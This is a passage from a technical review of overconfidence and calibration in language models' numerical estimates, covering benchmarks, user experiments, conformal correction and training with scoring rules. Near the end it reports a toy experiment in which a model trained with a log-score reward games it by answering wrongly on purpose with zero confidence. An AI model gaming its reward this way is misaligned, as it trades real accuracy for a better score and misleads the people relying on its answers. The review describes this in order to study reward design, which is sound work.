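Many recent models can reason for longer before they answer, and two studies from April 2026 seem to disagree about whether this helps. In the forecasting benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 69.7% at medium and 72.6% at high, and its interval score also improved. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were under three points and could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort made intervals wider relative to the best guess, but coverage did not change significantly. Two models without extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the others, so Hobor and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the way models represent uncertainty rather than to the reasoning.

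Missing answers explain part of the disagreement. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, some models answered fewer and easier questions at low effort, which made low effort look better than it was. Missing answers can't explain the result for Opus 4.5, which answered at least 98% of the questions at every setting with about the same accuracy. The kind of question probably matters more. The forecasting questions in this comparison came with background information, and a model can reason from a recent figure to a likely range. It has much less to reason from when asked how many Germans are extremely conscientious. Hobor and colleagues similarly argue that longer reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge.

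Widening intervals also raises coverage much less when they start out far too narrow. If errors are normally distributed, making intervals a fifth wider raises coverage from 65% to 74%, but from 9.5% (the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5) to only 11.4%. Extra effort could therefore have widened the intervals by a similar proportion in both studies but raised coverage noticeably in only one.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning should make overconfidence worse. For example, once a model has written down an area for Pennsylvania and a size for a penny, only arithmetic remains, and nearly all the probability falls on one exponent. If another run would have started from a different area, the final distribution leaves out that uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this effect but no measurements. Hobor and colleagues found wider intervals at higher effort, which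 suggests that the effect, if it exists, does not dominate when a model writes its interval after reasoning.

The two April studies also found different effects of search. Qin and Andriushchenko found that access to news articles improved both coverage and interval scores, especially for the open-weight models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. In a small test with 25 questions from each of their four data sets, Hobor and colleagues found that web search brought the best guess closer to the truth in only 39.8% of comparisons. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2, which was the least accurate model without search, seemed to benefit, but the gain could have been due to chance.

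These results are easier to reconcile than the ones on effort. The forecasting questions came from news stories, so earlier articles on the same subject were likely to help. Hobor and colleagues chose statistics that do not appear in print, so a search would mostly have found figures for other groups or definitions, which could easily make a good guess less accurate. In both studies, the weaker models gained most. The test by Hobor and colleagues measured the accuracy of the best guess, so it does not show whether search made the intervals better or worse calibrated.

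### Whether a stated number reports a belief

The second explanation assumes that the model has a degree of belief that the right question would reveal. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual methods would detect them. A stated number is one random draw from those the model might have written. The spread of repeated answers depends on the temperature, which the user can change. Token probabilities apply to pieces of text rather than to claims, so "yes" and "sure" have separate probabilities even when they mean the same thing. Two wordings of the same question can also give different results.

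Keeling and Street discuss claims that are true or false, but the same difficulty arises with numbers. If a model gives 0.7 a higher probability than 0.69, it may only be reproducing people's habit of rounding. This does not affect coverage, but it makes it hard to defend the view that token probabilities show what a model really believes while its written intervals misreport it.

Users often can't choose between these methods, because some commercial services expose too few token probabilities to build a distribution. They then have to rely on written intervals or pay to ask the same question many times. Even where token probabilities are available, they reveal little about uncertainty once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. In a test of two OpenAI models, Jhang found that after written reasoning, the first token of the number carried only 0.9 bits of uncertainty in one model and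 0.7 in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

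## Whether overconfidence misleads users more than other failures

Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that narrow distributions can make ordinary results look surprising and send experts after false leads. It is less clear that these distributions do more harm than vague answers or wrong signs.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose an analyst investigates every correlation that falls outside the prior's 95% interval. For the benchmark's 2,096 pairs, the coverage of the four priors implies these numbers:

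| Prior | Share outside the 95% interval | Pairs to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 5% | 105 |
| Uniform | 7.7% | 161 |
| Logit-based Calibrated Prior | 10.8% | 226 |
| Kernels with Scott's rule | 40.1% | 840 |
| Gaussian written by the model | 50.9% | 1,067 |

At ten minutes per pair, the analyst would spend about 178 hours with the Gaussian prior and about 38 with the calibrated prior. If the Gaussian prior's widths had matched GPT-4o's usual errors, roughly nine in ten of that prior's alarms would have disappeared.

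These excess alarms may or may not be false leads, because the benchmark doesn't record which correlations an expert would find new. The uniform prior's 161 alarms, for example, are the correlations closest to −1 and 1. A correct width doesn't remove every false lead either. GPT-4o had the wrong sign for about 444 pairs, and many of those will look surprising because of the model's mistake. Gong and Castro Fernandez acknowledge that a model can be wrong about a familiar relationship and flag it, and that a model with more knowledge than the expert can fail to flag a correlation the expert would have found useful.

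Wider intervals also lead analysts to miss discoveries. Gong and Castro Fernandez give a correlation of −0.2 as an example of a surprising result when the prior centres on 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, that result is seven standard deviations from the best guess. With the calibrated prior's kernel width of 0.4, it lies inside the 95% interval, so an analyst who investigated only correlations outside the interval would never look at it.

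### Thresholds and rankings

The counts above assume a fixed cut-off. An analyst with time for only ten correlations would instead sort the list by how surprising each one is and read the top ten. If every distribution is normal and three times too narrow, each correlation is three times as many standard deviations from the best guess as it should be. The order stays the same, so the analyst reads the same ten correlations as with correct widths.

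This holds if surprise means the number of standard deviations from the best guess. Gong and Castro Fernandez sort pairs by density, and overconfidence can change that order when the standard deviations differ between pairs. For example, suppose the correct standard deviations are 0.1 for one pair and 0.4 for another, and the observed correlations are 0.2 and 0.6 away from the best guesses. The densities are 0.54 and 0.32, so the second pair is more surprising. If both standard deviations are three times too small, the densities fall to about 0.0000002 and 0.0001, and the first pair becomes more surprising.

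GPT-4o wrote a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of pairs. Ignoring the truncation at −1 and 1, ranking these pairs by density depends only on how far off the best guess was, so a wider standard deviation shared by all of them would give the same ranking. The false-alarm argument therefore applies mainly to decisions that need a threshold, such as how many correlations to investigate or whether a particular result is surprising enough to follow up.

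### The Chicago test

Gong and Castro Fernandez tested whether their prior finds correlations that interest experts. When they built Nexus, experts had marked 15 of its 40,538 Chicago correlations as worth turning into hypotheses. Four of these concerned the idea that bike-sharing stations are more common in wealthier areas. Gong and Castro Fernandez mixed the 15 with 100 randomly chosen correlations from the same collection and compared four ways of sorting the 115.

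| Sorted by | Expert-marked among the first 10 | Average rank of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prior, lowest density first | 8 | 21.5 |
| RoBERTa, least expected first | 6 | 30.9 |
| Random order | 1.3 expected | 58.0 |
| Strength of correlation, strongest first | 0 | 95.4 |

The calibrated prior ranked all four bike-station correlations in the top six and the link between library visitors and book lending 95th. This is a good result, but it doesn't test the claim about overconfidence, because the test included neither the Gaussian prior nor the kernels with Scott's rule. Even with them, it would have been a weak test, because narrow widths matter least in sorting.

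The last row also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the success. An average rank of 95.4 out of 115 means that the experts had mostly marked weak correlations, so listing the weakest correlations first would give an average rank of 20.6, slightly better than the calibrated prior. A comparison with this trivial rule would have shown how much the model's knowledge added.

False leads would also be far more common in the full collection. Two of the 100 random correlations ranked in the top ten. If 2% of all 40,538 ranked as high, an expert would have to read about 800 correlations to find the same eight. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of that share, but even 1% would mean about 50 uninteresting correlations for each one that the experts had marked. Most of these false leads would arise because interesting correlations are rare, whatever the width of the prior.

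### Surprise as a guide for automated research

In the correlation study, surprise determines what an expert reads. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to choose which experiments a computer runs next. The system gives a language model a data set but no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, and other copies of the model write and run code to test it.

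The system measures surprise by asking the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the results. If k of n answers are "true" beforehand, the estimated degree of belief is

(1 + k) / (2 + n).

If k′ of n answers are "true" afterwards, it becomes

(1 + k + k′) / (2 + 2n).

A result counts as a surprise when the estimate reaches or crosses 0.5. The search then focuses on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, but occasionally covers others.

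Under this rule, surprises are rarer when the model is more confident. If it first answers "true" ten times out of ten, all ten later answers must be "false" to bring the estimate down to 0.5. If it first answers "true" six times out of ten, at least six of the later answers must be "false". An overconfident model could therefore fail to register evidence against its belief, the opposite of the failure that Gong and Castro Fernandez describe.

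On 21 data sets, with GPT-4o and 500 experiments per run, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering agreed that 67% of its surprises were surprising. They agreed with only 11% when the search instead used the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising. About a third of the system's surprises therefore did not surprise people, but we can't tell how many of these were due to overconfidence because the study did not vary the model's confidence.

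In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) found a different cause for many false leads. The original system asks for the model's prior belief without giving it the findings of earlier experiments, so a result that follows from an earlier one can count as a second discovery. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses that the system had counted as surprising, and judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

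Agarwal and colleagues then showed GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 experiments, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3, or about 37%. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones offset part of the drop. The false leads came from priors that lacked relevant information, which is a fault in the best guess. Widening the priors would not have supplied that information.

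The follow-up counts a surprise when the average belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by at least 0.3. If a model has no information about a hypothesis and starts at 0.5, any clear confirmation or refutation therefore counts as a surprise, so vagueness creates false leads. A model that starts at 0.9 and turns out to be right does not produce a surprise. Agarwal and colleagues list calibration and dependence on the wording of the prompt as limitations of their method.

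Surprise of this kind also depends on how well a model revises its beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' updated beliefs with those given by Bayes' rule, both in the game Twenty Questions and in an invented world of protein classes. The models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning, but did much better when they could reason and run code. A model that overreacts to a noisy result will record a surprise even if its prior was sensible.

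### Priors that outweigh the data

The harm from a narrow prior is easiest to calculate when someone combines it with data. Let the prior be normal with standard deviation s, and let single observations vary around the true value with standard deviation σ. The updated best guess is a weighted average of the prior's best guess and the average of the n observations:

(m × prior guess + n × data average) / (m + n), where m = σ² / s².

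The prior counts for as much as m observations. Because s is squared, a standard deviation that is k times too small makes the prior count for k² times as many observations as it should.

For a correlation near zero, σ is about 1, so a standard deviation of 0.1 gives GPT-4o's guess the same weight as 100 observations. Its typical error of about 0.33 would justify the weight of only about 9. Suppose the guess is 0.5, the true correlation is 0.2, and a sample of 100 observations also gives 0.2. With the narrow prior, the updated guess is 0.35, and its 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.49 still excludes the true value. With a standard deviation of 0.33, the updated guess is 0.22 and the interval is about 0.04 to 0.41. The updated guess comes within 0.05 of the true value after about 500 observations with the narrow prior and about 46 with the wider one.

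Zou and Liu restate a classical result on when a prior is worth using at all. For regression coefficients of standardised, uncorrelated variables, a prior whose best guess is off by e has a lower average squared error than no prior at every sample size, provided that e is at most √2 × s. If the error is larger, the prior helps only while

n ≤ σ² / (e² − 2s²).

With σ = 1, s = 0.1 and e = 0.33, the prior helps for up to 11 observations, and with any more the analyst would do better to ignore it. With s = 0.33, the same guess helps at every sample size. The best argument for treating overconfidence as the worse fault is that a prior that is too narrow can leave the analyst much worse off than having no prior, while one that is far too wide has little effect.

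Zou and Liu's experiments show this asymmetry. They compared language-model priors with the best of several conventional priors on 18 public data sets, using 20 observations to fit each model. The language-model priors clearly reduced the typical prediction error on six data sets, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%, although two of those four contained artificial data and their descriptions did not explain how it was generated. On an air-quality problem, the error rose by 17.5% with the language model's own widths, but by only 4.3% when the width around the same best guess was set from the data. But on three problems where the best guesses were good, the language model's own widths did better, by 0.5% to 2.5%.

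Analysts can also create overconfidence themselves. If they ask a model the same question 20 times and combine the answers as if they came from 20 independent experts, the prior carries the weight of 20 times as many observations. Zou and Liu found that 20 answers were no closer to the truth on average than one, so the extra weight is unjustified.

Renda and colleagues provide the main evidence that language models' priors nevertheless tend to help. They combined o4-mini's priors with small random samples and compared the resulting estimates with those from the same samples and an uninformative prior. The table gives the share of statistics for which o4-mini's prior led to the better estimate.

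| Data | 5 observations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Glassdoor) | 71.4% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 70.5% |
| Companies (PitchBook) | 69.6% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Health (NHANES) | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

The priors helped most often with companies, even though the models were overconfident about them. o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth than five observations in 50.8% of these cases, so the two were about equally accurate. If two independent estimates are equally accurate and have normal errors, their average beats either one about 65% of the time. Combining the prior with five observations beat the observations alone 69.6% of the time, which is at least as good, so overconfidence did not noticeably harm the combined estimate.

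But these percentages measure how often the priors helped, not by how much. A prior that improves 80 estimates by 1 unit each and worsens 20 by 10 units each helps 80% of the time but increases the average error. Renda and colleagues observe a similar pattern in the priors alone, which were often more accurate than a five-observation sample but had a larger average error. They also checked only the accuracy of the updated estimates, and an updated interval can be much too narrow even when the estimate inside it has improved, as in the example with 100 observations.

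### Experiments on users

The calculations so far assume that users follow a formula. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what people actually do in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 participants to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each participant made a choice, saw an AI system's advice and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The advice was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the stated confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

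| Stated confidence | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting correct advice) | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, underconfident | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, calibrated | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, overconfident | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Consistent with the claim, overconfidence led people to follow wrong advice more often, but underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice. Both reduced accuracy by similar amounts, and the difference between 6.5 and 7.2 points is well within chance. Only 26% of participants noticed the overconfidence and 29% the underconfidence, and most of the others thought the stated confidence was about right.

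In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues told people whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Misuse of the overconfident system fell to 32%, but disuse rose to 80%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly more than without the warning. Once people distrusted the stated confidence, they also distrusted the advice, even though the advice was as accurate as before.

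This experiment is the most direct test of the claim that overconfidence is worse, and it doesn't support it. However, the participants chose between three cities, so they never saw an interval, whose width would have been informative. Both faults were also only ten points, whereas GPT-4o's 95% intervals for correlations fell short of their stated coverage by 46 points. Li and colleagues expect that people might behave differently when more is at stake, as in medicine.

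Over-reliance may be harder to reduce than under-reliance. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) helped people judge more accurately how likely their own answers were to be right. The participants then rejected correct advice from an AI system less often and performed better, but they followed wrong advice as often as before. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that calibration alone is not enough to predict how much people rely on a system, and cites studies in which people relied more on systems that seemed human or gave explanations.

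Evidence on intervals comes mostly from what people say they prefer. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI predictions to ordinary users, some participants preferred a range of house prices to a single figure because it left room for negotiation. The study suggests that a narrower range may make people more confident in the prediction, and that people may give up their own judgement when a system seems very certain.

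### The case for narrow answers

A vague answer can be correct but useless. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster describe estimates as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since a coarse estimate is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. They examined this trade-off in three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that researchers should judge intervals by what they communicate to users as well as by calibration.

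On this view, a user might reasonably prefer an interval of 110 to 115 million ounces for the 2025 silver deficit to one of 0 to 500 million. The narrow interval misses the true value by only 2.6 million ounces, so anyone who planned around it would be nearly right. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author defend human overprecision on similar grounds. When asked who will win a party's nomination, a person may name one candidate because that is more informative than naming two, even though naming two is more likely to be right.

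This is a fair defence of the ranges a model gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular confidence level. It works less well when the user has asked for a 95% interval, because the user has then specified how to settle the trade-off. To give a more informative range, the model could state a 50% interval and label it correctly.

The evidence that people ignore vague answers is mixed. In the city experiment, people adopted 40% of the underconfident system's advice and 57% of the calibrated system's. But *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning* (2021) found that students considered predicted ranges for their results more reliable and credible than exact values. People seem to accept some vagueness, and may even trust it more than false precision, but these results don't show that they would act on an interval as wide as the calibrated prior's.

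Predicting the wrong sign can also be worse than stating too narrow a distribution. Suppose a leaflet lowers vaccination rates by 2 percentage points. One model predicts a fall of 4 points and another a rise of 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both models are overconfident, and their 95% intervals miss the true effect. A health agency that believes the first model will rightly withdraw the leaflet, but one that believes the second will print more copies.

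The width still matters, because an agency that requires a 90% probability of a rise would not act on the second model's prediction if its standard deviation were 4. Overconfidence causes much of its harm by leading users to act on best guesses that are badly wrong.

### Which failure costs most

Whether overconfidence misleads users more than other failures depends on what users lose when a forecast fails. The narrow, wide and reversed forecasters constructed in the discussion of the log-likelihood can illustrate this, because their average log scores are almost the same. One user might be a trader who stakes a fixed amount on the direction of each outcome and gains or loses in proportion to the outcome's size. Another might be a shop that orders stock up to a stated quantile of demand, with demand measured relative to its usual level. Each unsold unit costs the shop 1. If each unit of unmet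 demand costs 19, the shop should order up to the 95% quantile, and if it costs 999, up to the 99.9% quantile.

| Forecaster | Trader's average profit | Shop's average cost, shortage costs 19 | Shop's average cost, shortage costs 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Narrow (half the correct width) | 0.8 | 3.1 | 28.0 |
| Wide (3.55 times the correct width) | 0.8 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Reversed (wrong sign, correct width for its errors) | −0.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |

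Only a wrong sign hurts the trader, so overconfidence does no harm. For a shop with moderately expensive shortages, the narrow forecaster is the least harmful of the three faulty ones. When shortages are extremely harmful, as they might be for a hospital that stocks a life-saving drug, the narrow forecaster is by far the worst of the three.

Overconfidence misleads users more than other failures in some uses, but not as a general rule. It does so when rare misses are very harmful, when users apply a fixed cut-off to decide what counts as surprising, and when they combine a prior that has a poor best guess with a modest amount of data. It doesn't when users sort a list whose intervals have equal widths or bet on direction, and in the city experiment underconfidence did as much damage. None of these studies compared the effects of narrow intervals, vague intervals and wrong signs on the same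 users.

The degree of overconfidence matters as much as what the intervals are used for. If the shop with moderately expensive shortages relied on intervals that should be 1.3 times as wide, like Gemini 3.1 Pro's on forecasting questions, its costs would be about 9% higher than with correct intervals. If the intervals should be three times as wide, like GPT-4o's for correlations, its costs would roughly double.

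## Whether correcting the distributions afterwards solves the problem

Anyone who has questions with known answers can measure how far the coverage of a model's intervals falls below the stated level, then widen its later intervals accordingly. Optimists see overconfidence as a consistent error, like that of a scale that always reads two kilos too low, so a few dozen known answers should be enough to correct it. Sceptics reply that this corrects only the average coverage. The model's best guesses don't improve, and the widths of its intervals still don't show which guesses are poor, so intervals with the right coverage may be too wide to use.

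### Split conformal prediction

Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. both corrected their models' intervals with split conformal prediction. In this method, the analyst sets aside some questions with known answers, called the *calibration set*, and uses the errors on them to adjust the intervals for all other questions.

In a constructed example, a model states 80% intervals for nine percentages, and the analyst knows the true values.

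| Stated interval | Best guess | True value | Distance outside the interval | Error divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 20 to 28 | 24 | 30 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 40 to 50 | 45 | 57 | 7 | 1.20 |
| 5 to 7 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 30 to 36 | 33 | 27 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 60 to 70 | 65 | 64 | −4 | 0.10 |
| 15 to 19 | 17 | 25 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 50 to 58 | 54 | 45 | 5 | 1.13 |
| 2 to 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.25 |

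Only three of the nine intervals contain the true value. Epstein and colleagues use an additive correction. For an interval from L to U and a true value y, the score is the larger of L − y and y − U, which is negative if the interval contains the truth. The analyst sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up,

and 1 − α is the nominal level. Here k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 6. The analyst therefore moves both ends of every new interval outwards by 6 points, so an interval from 20 to 24 becomes 14 to 30.

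Hobor and colleagues divide the error of the best guess by the width of the stated interval, as in the last column. The eighth smallest of these scores is 1.5, so every new interval extends 1.5 times the stated width on each side of the best guess. The interval from 20 to 24, with a best guess of 22, becomes 16 to 28.

The two forms differ most for unusually narrow or wide intervals. The additive correction turns an interval from 2 to 3 into −4 to 9, and one from 40 to 60 into 34 to 66. The scaled correction turns them into 1 to 4 and 20 to 80. The scaled form is better if the model reliably gives wider intervals for harder questions. Hobor and colleagues chose it because their questions mix proportions with values in the thousands, for which no single added amount makes sense. But it can't widen an interval of zero width, which Epstein and colleagues instruct the model to give when nearly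 all the probability is on one power of ten.

This works because, if a tenth question is of the same kind as the first nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the widened interval contains the truth. The argument doesn't require a bell curve or good stated intervals.

The formula also implies a minimum number of known answers, because k can't exceed n. A 95% interval requires at least 19 and a 99% interval at least 99. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, which is slightly too few for their own 95% level because using the largest of 15 scores guarantees coverage of only 15/16, or about 94%.

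In the study, each calibration set had at most 30 questions (30% of 100). With 30 questions, k is also 30, so the largest miss set the width for all the other questions. Coverage would then average 97%, but it would vary with the questions in the calibration set, and about one random split in twenty would give less than 91%.

### Coverage after the correction

The correction worked as the theory predicts. Epstein and colleagues report nearly perfect calibration for all three of their commercial models. Hobor and colleagues report coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and data set, where the original intervals had contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time.

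Interval scores also improved on the powers-of-ten puzzles. These are the scores at the 99% level, where lower is better:

| Model | Original intervals | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 237.6 | 109.0 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 321.9 | 122.2 | 62% |
| Grok | 318.6 | 125.3 | 61% |
| Average | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction reported in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4o-mini alone. The average score fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 28% at the 95% level.

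The corrected scores are still very high. Each power of ten between an interval and an answer outside it adds 200 to the score, so if 99% intervals miss exactly 1% of the time, their average score is the average width plus twice the average distance of the misses. GPT-4o-mini's corrected score of 109 therefore means that its intervals spanned dozens of powers of ten, that the few misses were dozens of powers of ten away, or both. Most answers in the benchmark lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰. Stating that range for every question would give a score of 60 for the width, plus penalties for the answers outside it. Epstein and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it is unclear how much information about the individual question the corrected 99% intervals still contain.

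Conformal prediction reaches the nominal coverage level whatever the original intervals were like, so Hobor and colleagues can't conclude from the restored coverage that the overconfidence is systematic. Even randomly generated intervals would reach that level after correction, though they would be extremely wide. Testing whether the error is systematic requires the widths of the corrected intervals or their interval score, and the paper reports neither.

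The paper does state that the scaling factors typically range from 2 to 5, and that intervals must therefore grow 2 to 5 times. But its formula makes them 4 to 10 times as wide, because it multiplies the full stated width by the factor and extends the interval that far on each side of the best guess. For example, with a factor of 3, an interval from 37 to 43 around a best guess of 40 becomes 22 to 58, which is 36 points wide instead of 6. Making the interval only 3 times as wide would give 31 to 49.

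### A fixed width, a temperature and a lookup table

The best evidence that correcting the distributions afterwards works comes from the correlation study. Gong and Castro Fernandez fitted a single kernel width, which took the prior's information content from far worse than the uniform baseline to clearly better on pairs not used for the fitting. This improvement wasn't guaranteed, because if GPT-4o's best guesses had been worthless, no width could have made the score much better than the baseline. The error was therefore regular enough for a single constant to remove most of its effect on the score, at least when all the pairs came from the same collections.

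*Temperature scaling* also uses a single constant, but applies it to the token probabilities. It raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T).

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. With T = 2, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become 59%, 26% and 15%. The order of the probabilities never changes, so the most likely value stays the same. Epstein and colleagues describe choosing the T with the lowest average interval score on their training questions.

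The method uses the 20 most likely first tokens, and flattening can only redistribute probability among those values. If the correct exponent is not one of them, it gets no probability at any temperature, though it can still fall inside the final interval if it lies between two listed exponents. A kernel doesn't have this limitation, because it spreads some probability to every value in the range.

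Both methods start from the model's own probabilities. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fixed rules to set the width of the distribution. For a numerical question, the model reads evidence that a search has already collected, one item at a time, and reports the value that each item implies. The system then assigns each value a standard deviation from a fixed table, starting at 8% for direct evidence about the quantity, 18% for evidence about a related quantity and 45% for background. It adjusts this for factors such as the quality of the source and the age of the evidence. It then combines the values with a prior using standard Bayesian updating, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation.

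One of their examples is a forecast of Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026, which turned out to be 249.41 dollars. The prior, from seven earlier daily highs, had a mean of 250.74 and a standard deviation of 7.52. After 17 items of evidence, the mean was 250.16 and the standard deviation 5.70, giving an 80% interval of 242.8 to 257.5. When the same model read all the evidence at once, its direct forecast was 249.0, with an interval of 245.5 to 253.5. Both intervals contain the true price, but the direct forecast was closer and its interval about half as wide. A correction table that generally widens intervals will also widen some that were already wide enough.

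Over all 52 numerical questions, LEAP had a better continuous ranked probability score than direct forecasting with each of five models. Chen and colleagues divide this score, where lower is better, by the size of the true value and cap it at 1. LEAP barely changed the score for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0.259 to 0.258, but lowered it from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini. An average of 0.54 is only possible if many forecasts miss by about the size of the true value. Narrow intervals alone don't produce errors that large, so most of GPT-5.4-mini's gain probably came from more accurate best guesses.

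Chen and colleagues also report that LEAP roughly halved GPT-5.4-mini's calibration error, from 0.184 to 0.088. Calibration error here is the average gap between a model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is right. The result comes from a subset of 60 tasks and concerns questions with listed options. They don't report how often the numerical intervals contained the true value.

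The calibration error was 0.158 without the step that merges items from the same source, because the system then counted repeated reports as independent evidence. It was 0.213 without the prior, which is worse than direct forecasting. Chen and colleagues set the constants in advance rather than fitting them to known answers, so the method needs no calibration set, but it does not guarantee coverage.

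### Training with scoring rules

A more ambitious approach is to change the model itself, by rewarding it during training for honest uncertainty. *Reinforcement learning* has a model produce many answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confidence doesn't matter. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani, Puri and colleagues, introduced a reward called RLCR, which subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score:

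reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence that the model states. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating q = p gives the best average reward, which is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right.

The log score, which works well for judging finished distributions, fails here. With natural logarithms, the best average reward becomes

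p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0, so whenever the best available answer is less than 65% likely to be right, it pays to be wrong on purpose. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

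Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, using the open model Qwen3-8B. RLCR gave a calibration error of 0.02 instead of 0.34 on medical diagnoses and 0.13 instead of 0.48 on trivia questions with missing information, but only 0.53 instead of 0.56 on programming tasks. They then trained the model to give three answers with a confidence for each. This version's calibration error on the trivia questions was 0.31, much worse than the single-answer version's. Its three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Puri and colleagues report that training did not remove this tendency.

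These experiments concern answers that are right or wrong, but Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict numbers in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. They had the model answer each question 12 times and scored the 12 numbers together as a distribution, using the continuous ranked probability score. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the score would worsen without it. Suppose the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Then 8 and 4 each earn 0.36, and 3 earns 0.11. Although 8 has the largest squared error, it earns as much as 4 because it is the only answer above the true value.

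Park and colleagues tested this on five data sets about the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. With the new reward, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.15 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.42 after training with squared error. They measured coverage after adjusting the variances of all the trained models, so the 0.03 is the result of training and correction together. The 0.42 suggests that a later adjustment isn't always enough. Squared error rewards a model for giving the same answer every time, and if the answers hardly differ, multiplying their spread by a constant may not help much.

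Training also improved the best guesses, which widening the distributions afterwards can't do. On one of the molecular data sets, the typical error fell from 2.76 to 2.36 kilocalories per mole. The results were good except for the speed of graphics-chip programs, where Park and colleagues found a worse continuous ranked probability score than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.339 against 0.307). The best guesses were better there, but the distributions were too narrow for a few difficult cases. This fits the score's milder penalty on narrow distributions.

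In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates how much faster one GPU program will run than another by writing out probabilities for eight ranges. The table shows how three rewards changed the results of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which started with a calibration error of 0.441 and an average forecast error of 0.643.

| Reward | Change in calibration error | Change in forecast error |
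|---|---|---|
| Correct range only | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct range and continuous ranked probability score | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct range and Brier score | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Training with the Brier score helped most, but it left a calibration error of about 0.335, and the best guesses got worse. Khan and colleagues had expected the continuous ranked probability score to do better because it gives credit for near misses. The size of the penalties may explain why it didn't. If the model puts all its probability on the range next to the correct one, the Brier penalty is 1, but the continuous ranked probability penalty is only 1/7, so the reward for naming the correct range outweighs that smaller penalty.

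Training also requires access to the model's weights, and each of Park and colleagues' runs took one to two days on four high-end chips. Conformal prediction requires only the model's answers, so it can also correct commercial models.

### When the new questions are different

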